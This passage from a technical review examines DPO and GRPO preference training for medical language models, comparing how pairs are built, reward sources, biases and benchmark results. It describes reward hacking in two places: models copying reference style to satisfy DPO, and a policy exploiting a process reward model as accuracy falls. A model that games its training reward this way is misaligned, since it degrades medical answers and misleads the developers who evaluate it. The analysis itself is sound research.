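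Sometimes the developer wants a change of style. Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, used doctors' brief online replies as the rejected answers and a language model's more soothing versions as the preferred ones. DPO raised an automatic score for empathy to 0.70, from 0.67 with SFT, but the answers shared fewer words with the doctors' original replies. Some of that difference comes from the change of tone, but the substance can change too. In the paper's example about a painful eardrum, the empathetic reply drops the doctor's explanation of how an eardrum heals and adds advice to avoid loud noises.

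Ranking several answers from one model keeps their styles more similar. Hein and colleagues had a model write four reports for each X-ray and scored them against the radiologist's report. They used the highest-scoring report as the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. When they scored with GREEN, which uses a language model to check reports for clinical errors, the preferred reports averaged only 6.9% longer than the rejected ones. Yet after DPO the model's reports grew from 55.8 to 140.2 words, mostly through repetition.

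Hein and colleagues responded by dividing a report's GREEN score by its length relative to the radiologist's report whenever it was the longer of the two. They used this corrected score to choose the training settings but left the pairs unchanged, and the best version's reports averaged 68.7 words. DPO also made the reports more accurate, raising the average F1 for chest findings from 47.9 to 51.4 with GREEN's pairs and to 53.7 with pairs from BERTScore, a general-purpose measure of similar wording that takes less compute.

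Inserting errors gives the developer more control, but the model only learns to avoid the errors that someone thought to insert. *PVminerLLM2* (2026), which extracts what patients say about their care, based its inserted errors on mistakes an SFT model had made. For each correct annotation, the researchers made three rejected versions by swapping in a commonly confused label, deleting an item or adding a false one. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) used a model's errors directly. The researchers ran their SFT model's scripts for medical calculations, kept those that failed or gave wrong results, and paired them with correct scripts that often differed by only a coefficient or variable.

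A model can also often be right about collapsed lungs without using the image, if most X-rays in the collection show none. Corrupted images address this weakness. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, used a second real image instead of noise. If the model wrongly reports a right lung opacity, they find another patient's X-ray that does show one and reverse the preference for that image. The model can only satisfy both pairs by using the images.

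### Nine constructions compared with SFT

In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues tested whether such pairs improve on SFT. They used two medical vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, each with about 7 billion parameters. They took 10,000 instructions from each model's original training data and used them for SFT and as the basis for nine DPO formulations. Five formulations changed only the text, two changed only the image and two changed both. In one text-only formulation, GPT-4o inserted errors into the reference answer to make the rejected one. In another, the model wrote the rejected answer from a noisy image. Two more were the same but with an added SFT term, and the fifth ranked 20 of the model's own answers by similarity to the reference.

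Completeness in the table is the percentage of the reference's facts that an answer conveys, with half credit for partial matches.

| Model | Task | Base | SFT | Range over nine DPO versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Question answering (accuracy) | 38.7 | 41.0 | 39.0 to 42.0 |
| | Captioning (completeness) | 9.1 | 9.7 | 8.2 to 12.2 |
| | X-ray reports (completeness) | 15.8 | 11.0 | 10.8 to 18.3 |
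| HuatuoGPT-Vision | Question answering (accuracy) | 49.1 | 51.9 | 49.6 to 53.2 |
| | Captioning (completeness) | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.4 to 23.0 |
| | X-ray reports (completeness) | 21.8 | 21.9 | 21.5 to 22.8 |

Every DPO version answered questions better than the base model, but only seven of the 18 beat SFT. No method of building pairs was best throughout. Training on pairs with errors inserted by GPT-4o gave LLaVA-Med its most complete captions, but lowered the completeness of its X-ray reports from 15.8 to 11.0. The most complete reports came from ranking the model's own answers, the only method in which the model had also written the preferred text. This may mean that training on reference texts as the preferred answers teaches a model an unhelpful style, although HuatuoGPT-Vision showed no similar pattern.

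Kim and colleagues suggest that much of DPO's apparent benefit may come from additional training. In their test of longer training, every DPO version of LLaVA-Med got worse after the third pass through the data, which rules out extra passes as the explanation. The 10,000 examples themselves may still explain the gain, since SFT on them worked about as well.

**Errors in reading the image.** A physician and a medical student examined 40 captions and 40 X-ray reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. They called a misreading severe if it could compromise the diagnosis, and minor if it left the clinical meaning largely intact. MMedPO, in the last row, combines GPT-4o's errors with noise over the relevant part of the image.

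| Version | Captions: severe | Captions: minor | Reports: severe | Reports: minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 82.5% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 15.0% |
| SFT | 85.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| DPO with GPT-4o's errors | 50.0% | 30.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| MMedPO | 67.5% | 17.5% | 60.0% | 35.0% |

With GPT-4o's errors, severe misreadings fell from 33 captions to 20, minor ones rose from 3 to 12, and captions with no misreading rose from 4 to 8. This improvement is worthwhile, but SFT did not provide it and it mostly did not show up in the completeness scores. The model is still far from usable, because half its captions could mislead a clinician.

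Kim and colleagues built pairs to target four mistakes that the reviewers found repeatedly: naming the wrong type of image, confusing left and right or other positions, naming the wrong body part, and being too vague about location. They listed keywords for each mistake and searched the training data for them. Where an answer contained "right", GPT-4o changed it to "left" and kept the other clinical details, length and tone the same. For the image pairs, they looked for a similar image that differed only in the targeted attribute.

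LLaVA-Med's accuracy on the question-answering tests rose to 45.6%, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier DPO version and 41.0% for SFT. On questions about the type of image, it rose from a previous best of 63.6% to 69.4%. Questions about side and position remained hard, though accuracy rose from 32.9% to 36.0%.

The gain is clear, but part of it may come from the choice of examples. Three versions of the targeted method scored within 0.2 points of one another, although one contrasted only texts and another only images. All three used examples chosen for their keywords, and Kim and colleagues didn't try SFT on those same examples. They also tested the targeted pairs only on question answering, so it is unclear whether the pairs would further reduce severe misreadings in captions and reports.

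### Which words receive the reward

DPO's implied reward for an answer is a sum over its words, so a high total can come from clinical content such as "left lung" or from stock phrasing such as "the image shows". In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied which words contribute most. They compared DPO with MMedPO and their own method, FIRE-MPO, which rewards only the words that differ between the two answers in a pair.

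All three trained models scored the same chest X-ray reports, along with versions containing medical errors. A program marked the medical words, such as findings, body parts and measurements. For each report, the researchers added up the log-ratios of the medical words under each model and recorded which model gave the highest total, or the lowest if the report contained errors. They did the same for the other words. Log-ratios of different words in a sentence aren't directly comparable, so the comparison has to be between models scoring the same word after the same text.

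| Words scored | DPO | MMedPO | FIRE-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical words in correct reports | 14.0% | 27.0% | 59.0% |
| Other words in correct reports | 36.2% | 33.4% | 30.4% |
| Medical words in incorrect reports | 16.5% | 25.1% | 58.4% |
| Other words in incorrect reports | 34.8% | 33.6% | 31.6% |

Each figure is the share of reports on which the method won, and chance is 33.3%. FIRE-MPO leads only on medical words, so it hasn't simply moved further from the reference model on every word. But the test only ranks the three models, so DPO could have come a close second on every report it lost, and its 14.0% isn't the share of its reward that went to medical words. The test may also have favoured FIRE-MPO, because the incorrect reports came from the pairs built for that method.

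### How reference texts teach style

The researchers also tracked DPO training on pairs in which the preferred answer was a reference text and the rejected answer was the model's own. The references were short, while the model usually gave a long explanation. During training, preference accuracy rose and the model's answers shrank to about the length of the references, but medical accuracy barely improved. The researchers call this stylistic reward hacking, because the model satisfies the training objective by copying the style of the preferred answers.

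In one of their examples, the models were asked whether the angles between the diaphragm and ribs were preserved on an X-ray. The original model correctly said yes and explained what this meant. The DPO model answered only "No", which was wrong and gave a clinician no reasoning to check.

Reference texts are also usually off-policy, meaning that the model did not write them. *P²-DPO* (2026) uses a looser definition, which counts an answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than a negligible probability. The KL penalty makes it hard for DPO to reach answers that are unlikely under the reference model. *P²-DPO* argues that DPO cannot learn an answer the reference model would never write, which is too strong because a language model gives almost any answer some probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, giving an answer a reward 1 higher than the others multiplies its probability relative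 to theirs by about 22,000 under the best policy. This raises a one-in-a-million answer to about 2%, but a one-in-a-trillion answer stays negligible.

*CroCo* (2026) found a similar difference outside medicine. DPO on another model's answers improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points and often not at all, while DPO on its own answers came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred answers and much less on that of the rejected ones, so expert knowledge still matters. A developer therefore wants preferred answers that are as accurate as an expert's, in wording the model might have produced itself.

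FIRE-MPO uses minimal edits to build pairs that differ almost only in substance. If the model writes "The opacity is in the right lung" and the correct side is left, another language model changes only "right" to "left". The edited version becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one. If the original was correct, the second model inserts a plausible error, and the original becomes the preferred answer. For X-ray reports, the instructions allow the second model to change at most two or three words per sentence.

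These pairs would help even with ordinary DPO. The words before the edit are the same in both answers and follow the same text, so their log-ratios cancel in the margin. Words after the edit can still affect the margin, because their probabilities depend on whether "left" or "right" came before them. FIRE-MPO removes this effect by counting only the edited words.

The researchers trained HuatuoGPT-Vision with the same loss on three kinds of pairs and tested it on two sets of questions about medical images.

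| Preferred and rejected answers | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Reference text against model output | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| Both in the short style of the references | 62.1% | 61.2% |
| Both in the model's own style | 63.6% | 58.1% |

Matching the style of the two answers improved accuracy on both SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Using the model's own style worked better on SLAKE, but using the references' style was 3 points better on VQA-RAD, where answers tend to be short. So the evidence is stronger for matching the two styles than for using the model's style in particular.

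Hu and colleagues found much the same for X-ray reports. They had GPT-4o rewrite the model's report to include the radiologist's findings while keeping the model's wording. When they used the radiologist's original report instead, the trained model's output matched the wording of the reference reports slightly better, but F1 for findings fell from 0.654 to 0.638. The model scored 0.627 before DPO, so using the original reports lost more than half of the gain. When GPT-4o wasn't given a list of the specific findings to correct, training on its rewritten reports made the model worse than it had been before DPO.

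### FIRE-MPO's results and the KL term

The main results average the scores on SLAKE, VQA-RAD and a set of chest X-ray reports. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers to the questions, and GREEN scored the reports.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | FIRE-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 61.2 | 64.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.2 | 62.7 | 67.4 |

FIRE-MPO beat DPO by 5.3 and 4.7 points, but it beat the best competing method by only 1.6 and 1.3 points. In both cases, that method also limited the reward to part of the answer. Most of FIRE-MPO's advantage over DPO therefore seems to come from this limit, which several methods share. It is also unclear which pairs the DPO model learned from. Its scores are identical to those for DPO with minimal edits, but its one-word answers in the paper's examples look like the result of training on reference texts.

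FIRE-MPO also adds noise over the relevant part of the image and reverses the preference. When the left lung is obscured, training favours the answer "right lung" over the correct "left lung", to stop the model from giving the correct answer without evidence. A medical model should instead answer that it can't tell. This step raised the average only from 69.3 to 69.7.

The KL term had a much larger effect. When only a few words carry a reward, the rest of the answer gets little direct guidance and can become bad or repetitive. FIRE-MPO therefore penalises the KL divergence in both directions. The forward direction discourages the policy from giving low probability to words that the reference model would use, and the reverse direction discourages it from using words that the reference model makes very unlikely. The table shows the results for HuatuoGPT-Vision with different KL terms.

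| KL term | SLAKE | VQA-RAD | X-ray reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 60.8 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| Reverse only | 66.4 | 59.7 | 81.0 | 69.0 |
| Forward only | 66.0 | 59.7 | 78.8 | 68.2 |
| Both | 68.1 | 60.3 | 80.7 | 69.7 |

Without a KL term, the score for reports fell by 22 points, while the scores for questions hardly changed. Long reports give the model more room to drift. The paper attributes the fall to removing forward KL, but its table shows that reverse KL alone prevents the fall, so including a KL term matters far more than its direction.

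Even this result may not apply to other models. The scores without a KL term are identical to those of Mask-DPO, a competing method, so the two rows probably describe the same run. With Qwen3-VL, Mask-DPO did not collapse and scored 75.1 on reports, close to FIRE-MPO's 76.2.

Minimal edits may also make the model less likely to give the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues found that preferred answers lost the most probability when the two answers were very similar, and minimal edits make them as similar as possible. Training a model to prefer "left" to "right" could in principle raise the probability of "both lungs" instead.

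### Checks before training

**Length.** The simplest check is to count the words in both answers and see how often the longer one is preferred. *BA-DPO* treats one answer as markedly longer if it has at least 1.5 times as many words. In one general dataset, 58.7% of the human judgements involved such a difference, and raters chose the longer answer 2.7 times as often as the shorter one. In expert comparisons, some of the preference for longer answers may reflect useful detail, which clinicians tend to like. In constructed pairs, a bias towards longer answers is usually an accident that the developer can correct.

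There is no safe threshold for the difference in length between preferred and rejected answers. In Hein's study, a 6.9% difference preceded reports that grew far too long, but the pairs for the group's newer model differed by 19.3% and its reports grew only from 46.8 to 60.9 words, close to the radiologists' average of 58.4. The developer should compare the preferred answers with the length that users need, as well as with the rejected answers.

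The instructions given to the model that writes the pairs can greatly affect how much the answers differ in style. When *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of conversations about autism therapy, removed the instruction to make minimal edits, preferred answers became 40% longer and rejected ones 19% longer, and the two differed in many unimportant words. Filtering the pairs can also introduce a bias. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), the shorter answer was preferred in 40.3% of all pairs, but in 80.6% of the tenth that one selection method kept. The length check therefore needs repeating on the final set.

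Headings, bullet points, stock openings and disclaimers can all reveal which answer is preferred. A developer can check for this by training a small classifier to pick the preferred answer from length and formatting alone, then testing it on pairs it hasn't seen. If it does much better than 50%, the policy can learn the same shortcut. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) also tries to predict the labels after scrambling the word order. That test barely detected a marker the researchers had planted, scoring 0.51 where chance is 0.50. Another test detected the marker easily, so passing one test doesn't rule out a shortcut.

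Repeated text is also worth checking for, because a model can learn to avoid repetitive answers without learning anything about medicine. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, rejected answers were longer and less varied in vocabulary than preferred ones, possibly because the small models that wrote them sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

*DCRM* (2025) sorts preference datasets by whether the two answers in each pair come from the same source. If a physician wrote every preferred answer and a model wrote every rejected one, authorship alone predicts the label. Including each source among both the preferred and the rejected answers makes authorship less predictive. In FIRE-MPO, for example, the model's original answer is preferred in some pairs and rejected in others.

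It also matters whether both versions in a pair rely on the same facts. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians' edits to notes drafted by AI. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain information the model didn't have, such as a test result missing from its input. Such edits otherwise seem an ideal source of pairs, because clinicians correct the drafts anyway.

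Jeong and colleagues simulated such edits on hospital summaries and used the edited versions for SFT. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. Removing the unsupported additions before training largely prevented the damage. They didn't test DPO, but it would reward the same additions, because the additions are part of the difference between the edited note and the draft. Radiology reports have a similar problem when they call a finding "stable", since that compares it with an earlier scan the model may not have seen. An automatic check can catch many of these cases but needs some human review. The check Jeong and colleagues used agreed with clinicians on 78% of a sample of edits.

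*EAVer* (2026), which trains a model to check factual claims, tests whether the two answers in a pair differ only in their verdicts. It replaces the verdicts with placeholders and accepts the pair only if the answers are then identical. If two X-ray readings are meant to differ only in the side they name, replacing "left" and "right" with "[side]" should make them identical. The researchers also balanced the corrections, with 405 pairs changing "supported" to "unsupported" and 389 doing the reverse. X-ray pairs need a similar balance between left and right, or the model may learn to favour one side whatever the image shows.

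This test is too strict for some of the most important medical pairs. If the rejected answer omits an instruction to call an ambulance, the preferred one has to be longer, and no placeholder will make them match. A reviewer can still mark the added sentence as the decisive difference. To keep the model from learning to favour longer answers, the developer can add pairs in which the extra sentence is wrong or unnecessary and the shorter answer is preferred.

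## Training on scored answers with GRPO

DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, so if the model starts making a new mistake during training, there may be no pair to correct it. GRPO avoids this problem by training on the model's latest answers, but each new answer needs a score. Physicians can't grade tens of thousands of answers fast enough to keep up with training, so the developer has to get scores another way, and that choice largely determines what the model learns.

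### One training step

A GRPO step has four parts:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, choosing words at random according to their probabilities so that the answers differ.
2. A scorer gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the answer's advantage.
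4. An update makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable. Clipping and a KL penalty limit the change.

Suppose the patient on warfarin asks what to take for a sore knee, and the policy writes five answers.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol, why to avoid ibuprofen, and when to see a doctor | 1.0 | +0.4 | +1.45 |
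| Paracetamol, and why to avoid ibuprofen | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.73 |
| Paracetamol, with no warning | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.36 |
| Rest and an ice pack | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.36 |
| Ibuprofen, taken with food | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.45 |

The mean is 0.6. The squared differences from it average 0.076, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, about 0.28. (Some programs divide the sum of squares by four instead of five, which shrinks the largest advantages to 1.30.)

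An answer's advantage depends on the other scores in its group. The ice-pack answer becomes less likely here, but if the other four answers had all scored 0.2, its advantage would be +2. If all five answers recommended ibuprofen, GRPO would still reinforce whichever scored highest.

### The objective

Let $y_i$ be the $i$-th of $G$ answers to a question, $|y_i|$ its length in tokens and $A_i$ its advantage. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

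$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

The two sums average over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over questions and groups.

Clipping depends on the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, which is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. The ratio starts at 1 and changes if the developer makes several updates on the same group. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clipped objective gives no further gain for raising the probability of a token in a good answer once its ratio passes 1.2, or for lowering the probability of a token in a bad answer once its ratio falls below 0.8. Because the objective takes the smaller of the clipped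 and unclipped terms, clipping never blocks an update that would correct a move in the wrong direction. Shao and colleagues made only one update per group, so the ratio was still 1 and clipping had no effect.

**The KL penalty.** The term $D_{i,t}$ estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model on this token:

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

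The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model give a token the same probability, and positive otherwise. It is 0.19 if the policy has doubled the token's probability and 0.31 if the policy has halved it. Shao and colleagues multiplied the penalty by a $\beta$ of 0.04.

Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so a wrong dose in an otherwise good answer gains probability along with the rest. Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. This worked better in their mathematics experiments, but it requires a process reward model to score the steps.

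GRPO is based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF. Lambert notes that GRPO needs two copies of the model in memory, while PPO needs three. He adds that developers often use far more answers per question with GRPO, because an answer's advantage is defined only relative to the other answers to the same question.

### Groups with equal scores

If all five answers had scored 0.6, every difference from the mean would be zero, and so would the standard deviation. Programs usually add a tiny number to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage comes out as zero. The model learns nothing about the question from these scores, and only the KL penalty remains, pulling the policy back towards the reference model.

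This is common when the reward is simply right or wrong. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will be right 43% of the time, compared with 3% for a group of 32. In *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe training Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter medical model with groups of 32. At the start of each pass through the data, they also removed questions the model had mastered, which made training about 20% more efficient.

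Equal scores can do harm when the reward has several parts. *EFRame* (2025) points out that if every answer in a group is wrong, a small bonus for brevity determines the advantages, and GRPO reinforces the shortest wrong answer. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse because small differences in reward then produce advantages as large as big differences would. In the warfarin example, rewards a tenth as far apart would have produced the same advantages.

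### Biases from the two divisions

GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its length in tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1.45, the penalty per token is 0.0145 for a 100-token answer but 0.0048 for a 300-token one. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that this favours long wrong answers and short correct ones. Both are undesirable in medicine, because a long wrong answer may be more persuasive and a short correct one may omit a warning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias may partly explain why the answers from DeepSeek's R1-Zero kept getting longer during training, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning.

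**Dividing by the standard deviation.** In a group of eight with one correct answer, that answer has an advantage of +2.65. With four correct answers, each has an advantage of +1. The sizes of all eight advantages add up to 5.3 in the first group and 8 in the second, so the question as a whole gets less weight when only one answer is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that very easy and very hard questions get larger advantages than questions the model gets right half the time, but this is true only of the rare answer. The division does still give lopsided groups more weight than they would have without it. If the only answer marked correct is a lucky guess or a scoring error, training reinforces that answer most strongly.

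*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that when a group has only two answers, dividing by the group's standard deviation preserves only which one scored higher, much like a preference pair. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 therefore give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removes both divisions, but the practical benefit may be small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared it with standard GRPO on school mathematics, using a 1-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two short runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO.

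Even then, GRPO overestimates how far a correct answer to an easy question beats the average. If a model is right 95% of the time, a correct answer beats its true average by only 0.05. But the model learns from a group of eight answers only if at least one is wrong, so the group's mean is at most 0.875 and each correct answer seems to beat the average by at least 0.125. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this overestimate for very easy questions.

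### Where the score comes from

The same algorithm can train on very different judgements. Besides rubrics, medical developers have used four main sources.

| Source of reward | Whose judgement it contains | What it leaves unrewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Checked final answer | Whoever wrote the exam key or recorded the diagnosis | Sound reasoning, honest doubt, advice to the patient |
| Overlap with a reference text | The expert who wrote the text, but only through their choice of words | Correct findings in different words |
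| Cited evidence | Whoever entered the patient's record, and the developer who wrote the matching rule | Clinical relevance of the evidence |
| Reward model trained on preferences | The raters, and any model that labelled pairs for them | Anything the raters overlooked |

In the first of QuarkMed's two reinforcement learning stages, Li and colleagues trained the model on 69,000 questions with checkable answers, covering diagnosis, drugs, tests and medical exams. Exam answers had to match exactly, and diagnoses had to match a standard disease code. Because matching by code can reject a correct synonym, they added a language model to recognise synonyms and related terms, which raised diagnostic performance by 3 percentage points over rules alone. They acknowledge that the gains were concentrated in tasks with checkable answers, that counselling and long-term care planning remained undertrained,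 and that answers sometimes lost empathy or brevity.

**Overlap with a reference text.** *Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2025) rewarded chest X-ray reports for sharing words and phrases with the radiologist's report. This overlap is easy to compute, but it doesn't always reflect meaning. If the radiologist wrote "left lung opacity", "right lung opacity" shares two of the three words despite naming the wrong lung, while "hazy shadowing on the left side" shares only one despite being close in meaning.

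Their results can't show whether this matters, because they judged the reports with the same kinds of overlap score they used as the reward. They did test the model on classifying diseases and locating pneumonia, but used the version from before GRPO.

A better automatic score is possible. In *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score orthopaedic plans by checking whether they cover the decisions that physicians have listed as necessary. Across 8,292 evaluations, the rank correlation between these scores and specialists' rankings had a magnitude of 0.895. They report this agreement for a score used in testing, and a score may become less trustworthy once a model is trained to maximise it.

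**Cited evidence.** In *GLoC-EHR*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained a model to list evidence from a patient's record and then predict death in hospital, a long stay or readmission. A program gave credit for each listed finding that matched the record, and more credit for findings that few patients have. A finding present in 90% of training records earned 0.1, and one present in 5% earned 0.95. Repeated or unmatched findings earned nothing. If a response lists five findings worth 0.95, 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0, their average is 0.33, which becomes −0.34 when rescaled to a range from −1 to 1.

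After SFT, 58% of the findings the model listed matched nothing in the record. GRPO with the evidence terms cut this to 44%, while GRPO without them left it at 58%. Prediction accuracy was the same with or without these terms. The evidence terms also included a separate loss that trained the model to predict the outcome from its listed findings alone, so the reward may not account for the whole drop.

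A rate of 44% is still high, though some of it may be paraphrase that the word matching missed. The larger problem is that the reward favours rare findings, which aren't necessarily relevant. Shin and Kim also hid the cited findings from one of the model's two memories of the record. The predictions changed about as little as when they hid other findings, so the cited findings may not be the ones the prediction depends on.

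### A learned reward model in QuarkMed

In QuarkMed's second stage, Li and colleagues used reward models for qualities that no rule can check. For honesty, which here means medical accuracy, they first trained a language model to reason about answers and score them, using examples that people had calibrated. They used this model's scores on large numbers of answers to create preference pairs, then trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on these pairs and others labelled by people. Answers that the reward model scored wrongly or ambiguously went back to the annotators.

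For the helpfulness model, annotators compared several models' answers to each of tens of thousands of real user prompts. Two other scorers checked that the conclusion matched the reasoning and that the answer followed style rules. To counter tricks such as padding answers, the team kept labelling samples from the training run and updating the helpfulness model.

It isn't clear how much of this is expert preference. Medical experts reviewed the answers for SFT and corrected the labels for the first stage, but the report describes the people who judged helpfulness only as annotators. A language model also labelled many of the honesty pairs, so its mistakes could affect the reward.

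Li and colleagues then compared GRPO with DPO. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt for DPO, and scored eight answers per prompt for GRPO. Scores in the first row of the table are out of 5, and the others are out of 3.

| Quality | DeepSeek-R1 (for comparison) | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.60 | 3.49 | 3.84 |
| Honesty | 2.24 | 2.16 | 2.40 |
| Harmlessness | 2.76 | 2.72 | 2.88 |
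| Logic | 2.80 | 2.66 | 2.82 |
| Formatting | 2.92 | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 2.94 | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| Comprehensiveness | 2.60 | 2.72 | 2.56 |

GRPO scored higher than DPO on everything except comprehensiveness, where DPO led by 0.16. That difference matters if GRPO's answers leave out warning signs. The gain in honesty is encouraging, but the report doesn't state who graded the answers, how many there were or how large the margins of error are. It also omits the score of the SFT model that both methods started from. DPO scored lower than DeepSeek-R1, but R1 is a different model, so the comparison doesn't show that DPO made QuarkMed worse.

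GRPO also had more to learn from in this comparison, because DPO discarded the middle-scoring answers and the size of the score differences. GRPO worked better with this reward system, but the result doesn't show which method would make better use of a fixed set of expert comparisons. Studies that directly compare the two methods in medicine are rare, though there is another on infertility treatment.

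### Putting correctness before preference in G3PO

*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) ranks every correct answer above every wrong one and uses a process reward model to order the answers within each set. It then converts the ranks into evenly spaced advantages from +2 to −2. This ranking prevents a wrong answer with polished reasoning from beating a correct one, which could happen if a developer simply added a preference score to a correctness score.

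| Answer | Correct? | Process score | Equal-weight sum | Sum with 80% weight on process | G3PO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | +2 |
| B | Yes | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.52 | +1 |
| C | No | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0 |
| D | No | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.48 | −1 |
| E | No | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −2 |

With the heavier weight on process, C beats B despite being wrong. G3PO rules this out.

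However, G3PO can reward wrong answers. If only A were correct, the best wrong answer would rank second and receive +1, so training would make it more probable. Ordinary GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward would make all four wrong answers less probable. If every answer were wrong, G3PO would give the most convincing one +2, while GRPO would get no training signal from the group.

For the medical experiments, Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without SFT on 23,500 multiple-choice questions, sampling eight answers from the model for each question. They trained another version to assess risk of bias, meaning flaws in a clinical trial that could distort its results. The table gives accuracy in percent.

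| Test | Before training | GRPO | G3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59.8 | 64.4 | 65.8 |
| MedMCQA | 54.2 | 57.1 | 60.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 56.5 | 57.6 | 59.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, biology | 69.3 | 71.7 | 74.1 |
| Risk of bias, average of three tests | 35.0 | 57.7 | 59.5 |

G3PO averaged 65.2% on the four question-answering tests, 2.5 points more than GRPO. It also scored higher on 2,242 open-ended medical questions, with 48.1% against GRPO's 45.4% when Claude Opus 5 graded the answers against rubrics. There is no score for the original model on these questions, so it is unknown whether either method improved its open-ended answers.

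GRPO used only correctness and formatting in these experiments, while G3PO also used the process scores, so some of G3PO's lead may come from the extra information and not from the ranking. Pronesti and colleagues tested this only in mathematics, where GRPO averaged 37.4% with correctness alone and 39.5% with the best weighted sum, and G3PO reached 42.1%. By these figures, the ranking accounts for a little over half of the gain, though each result comes from a single training run.

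The medical "preferences" also differ from a clinician's choice between two answers, because they came from a process reward model whose training labels were based on clinical guidelines. Ranking by this model alone scored only 19.1% on the open-ended questions and produced unusable output on the multiple-choice tests.

Pronesti and colleagues also trained for three times as long on mathematics to see whether the policy would exploit the process model. It did under both methods:

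| Method | Training | Accuracy | Process score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the sum of both rewards | Standard | 76.4% | 0.65 | 410 |
| | Three times as long | 74.8% | 0.91 | 981 |
| G3PO | Standard | 78.1% | 0.64 | 395 |
| | Three times as long | 77.6% | 0.77 | 740 |

The process scores rose while accuracy fell. G3PO lost less accuracy because a high process score can't raise a wrong answer above a correct one. But if the answer check marks a valid synonym for a diagnosis as wrong, G3PO ranks that answer below every answer marked correct, however good its reasoning.

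### When to choose GRPO over DPO

GRPO suits tasks where a program can score a new answer cheaply and rarely gets it wrong, such as a dose calculation or a diagnosis with a standard code. DPO suits tasks that depend on expert judgements nobody can write down as a rule, such as how strongly to word a warning, because it can use those judgements directly. With GRPO, eight answers to each of 5,000 questions require 40,000 scores in one pass, which would cost $66,400 if physicians did the scoring at Bologna's $1.66 per rating.

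A reward model lets GRPO learn from expert preferences without this expense, but it can misjudge answers, and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. QuarkMed's developers had tens of thousands of prompts and could keep relabelling. DPO is probably safer for a hospital with a few thousand preference pairs and no further access to the raters.

GRPO also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If 1% of answers are correct, a group of eight has only an 8% chance of containing a correct one. When Luo and colleagues went straight to GRPO without SFT, one of their overlap scores was 0.05, compared with 0.13 for the full sequence. Pronesti and colleagues could skip SFT because their model already answered about 60% of the medical questions correctly. DPO can train the model on a good answer that it would rarely write, although the model learns less from such answers.

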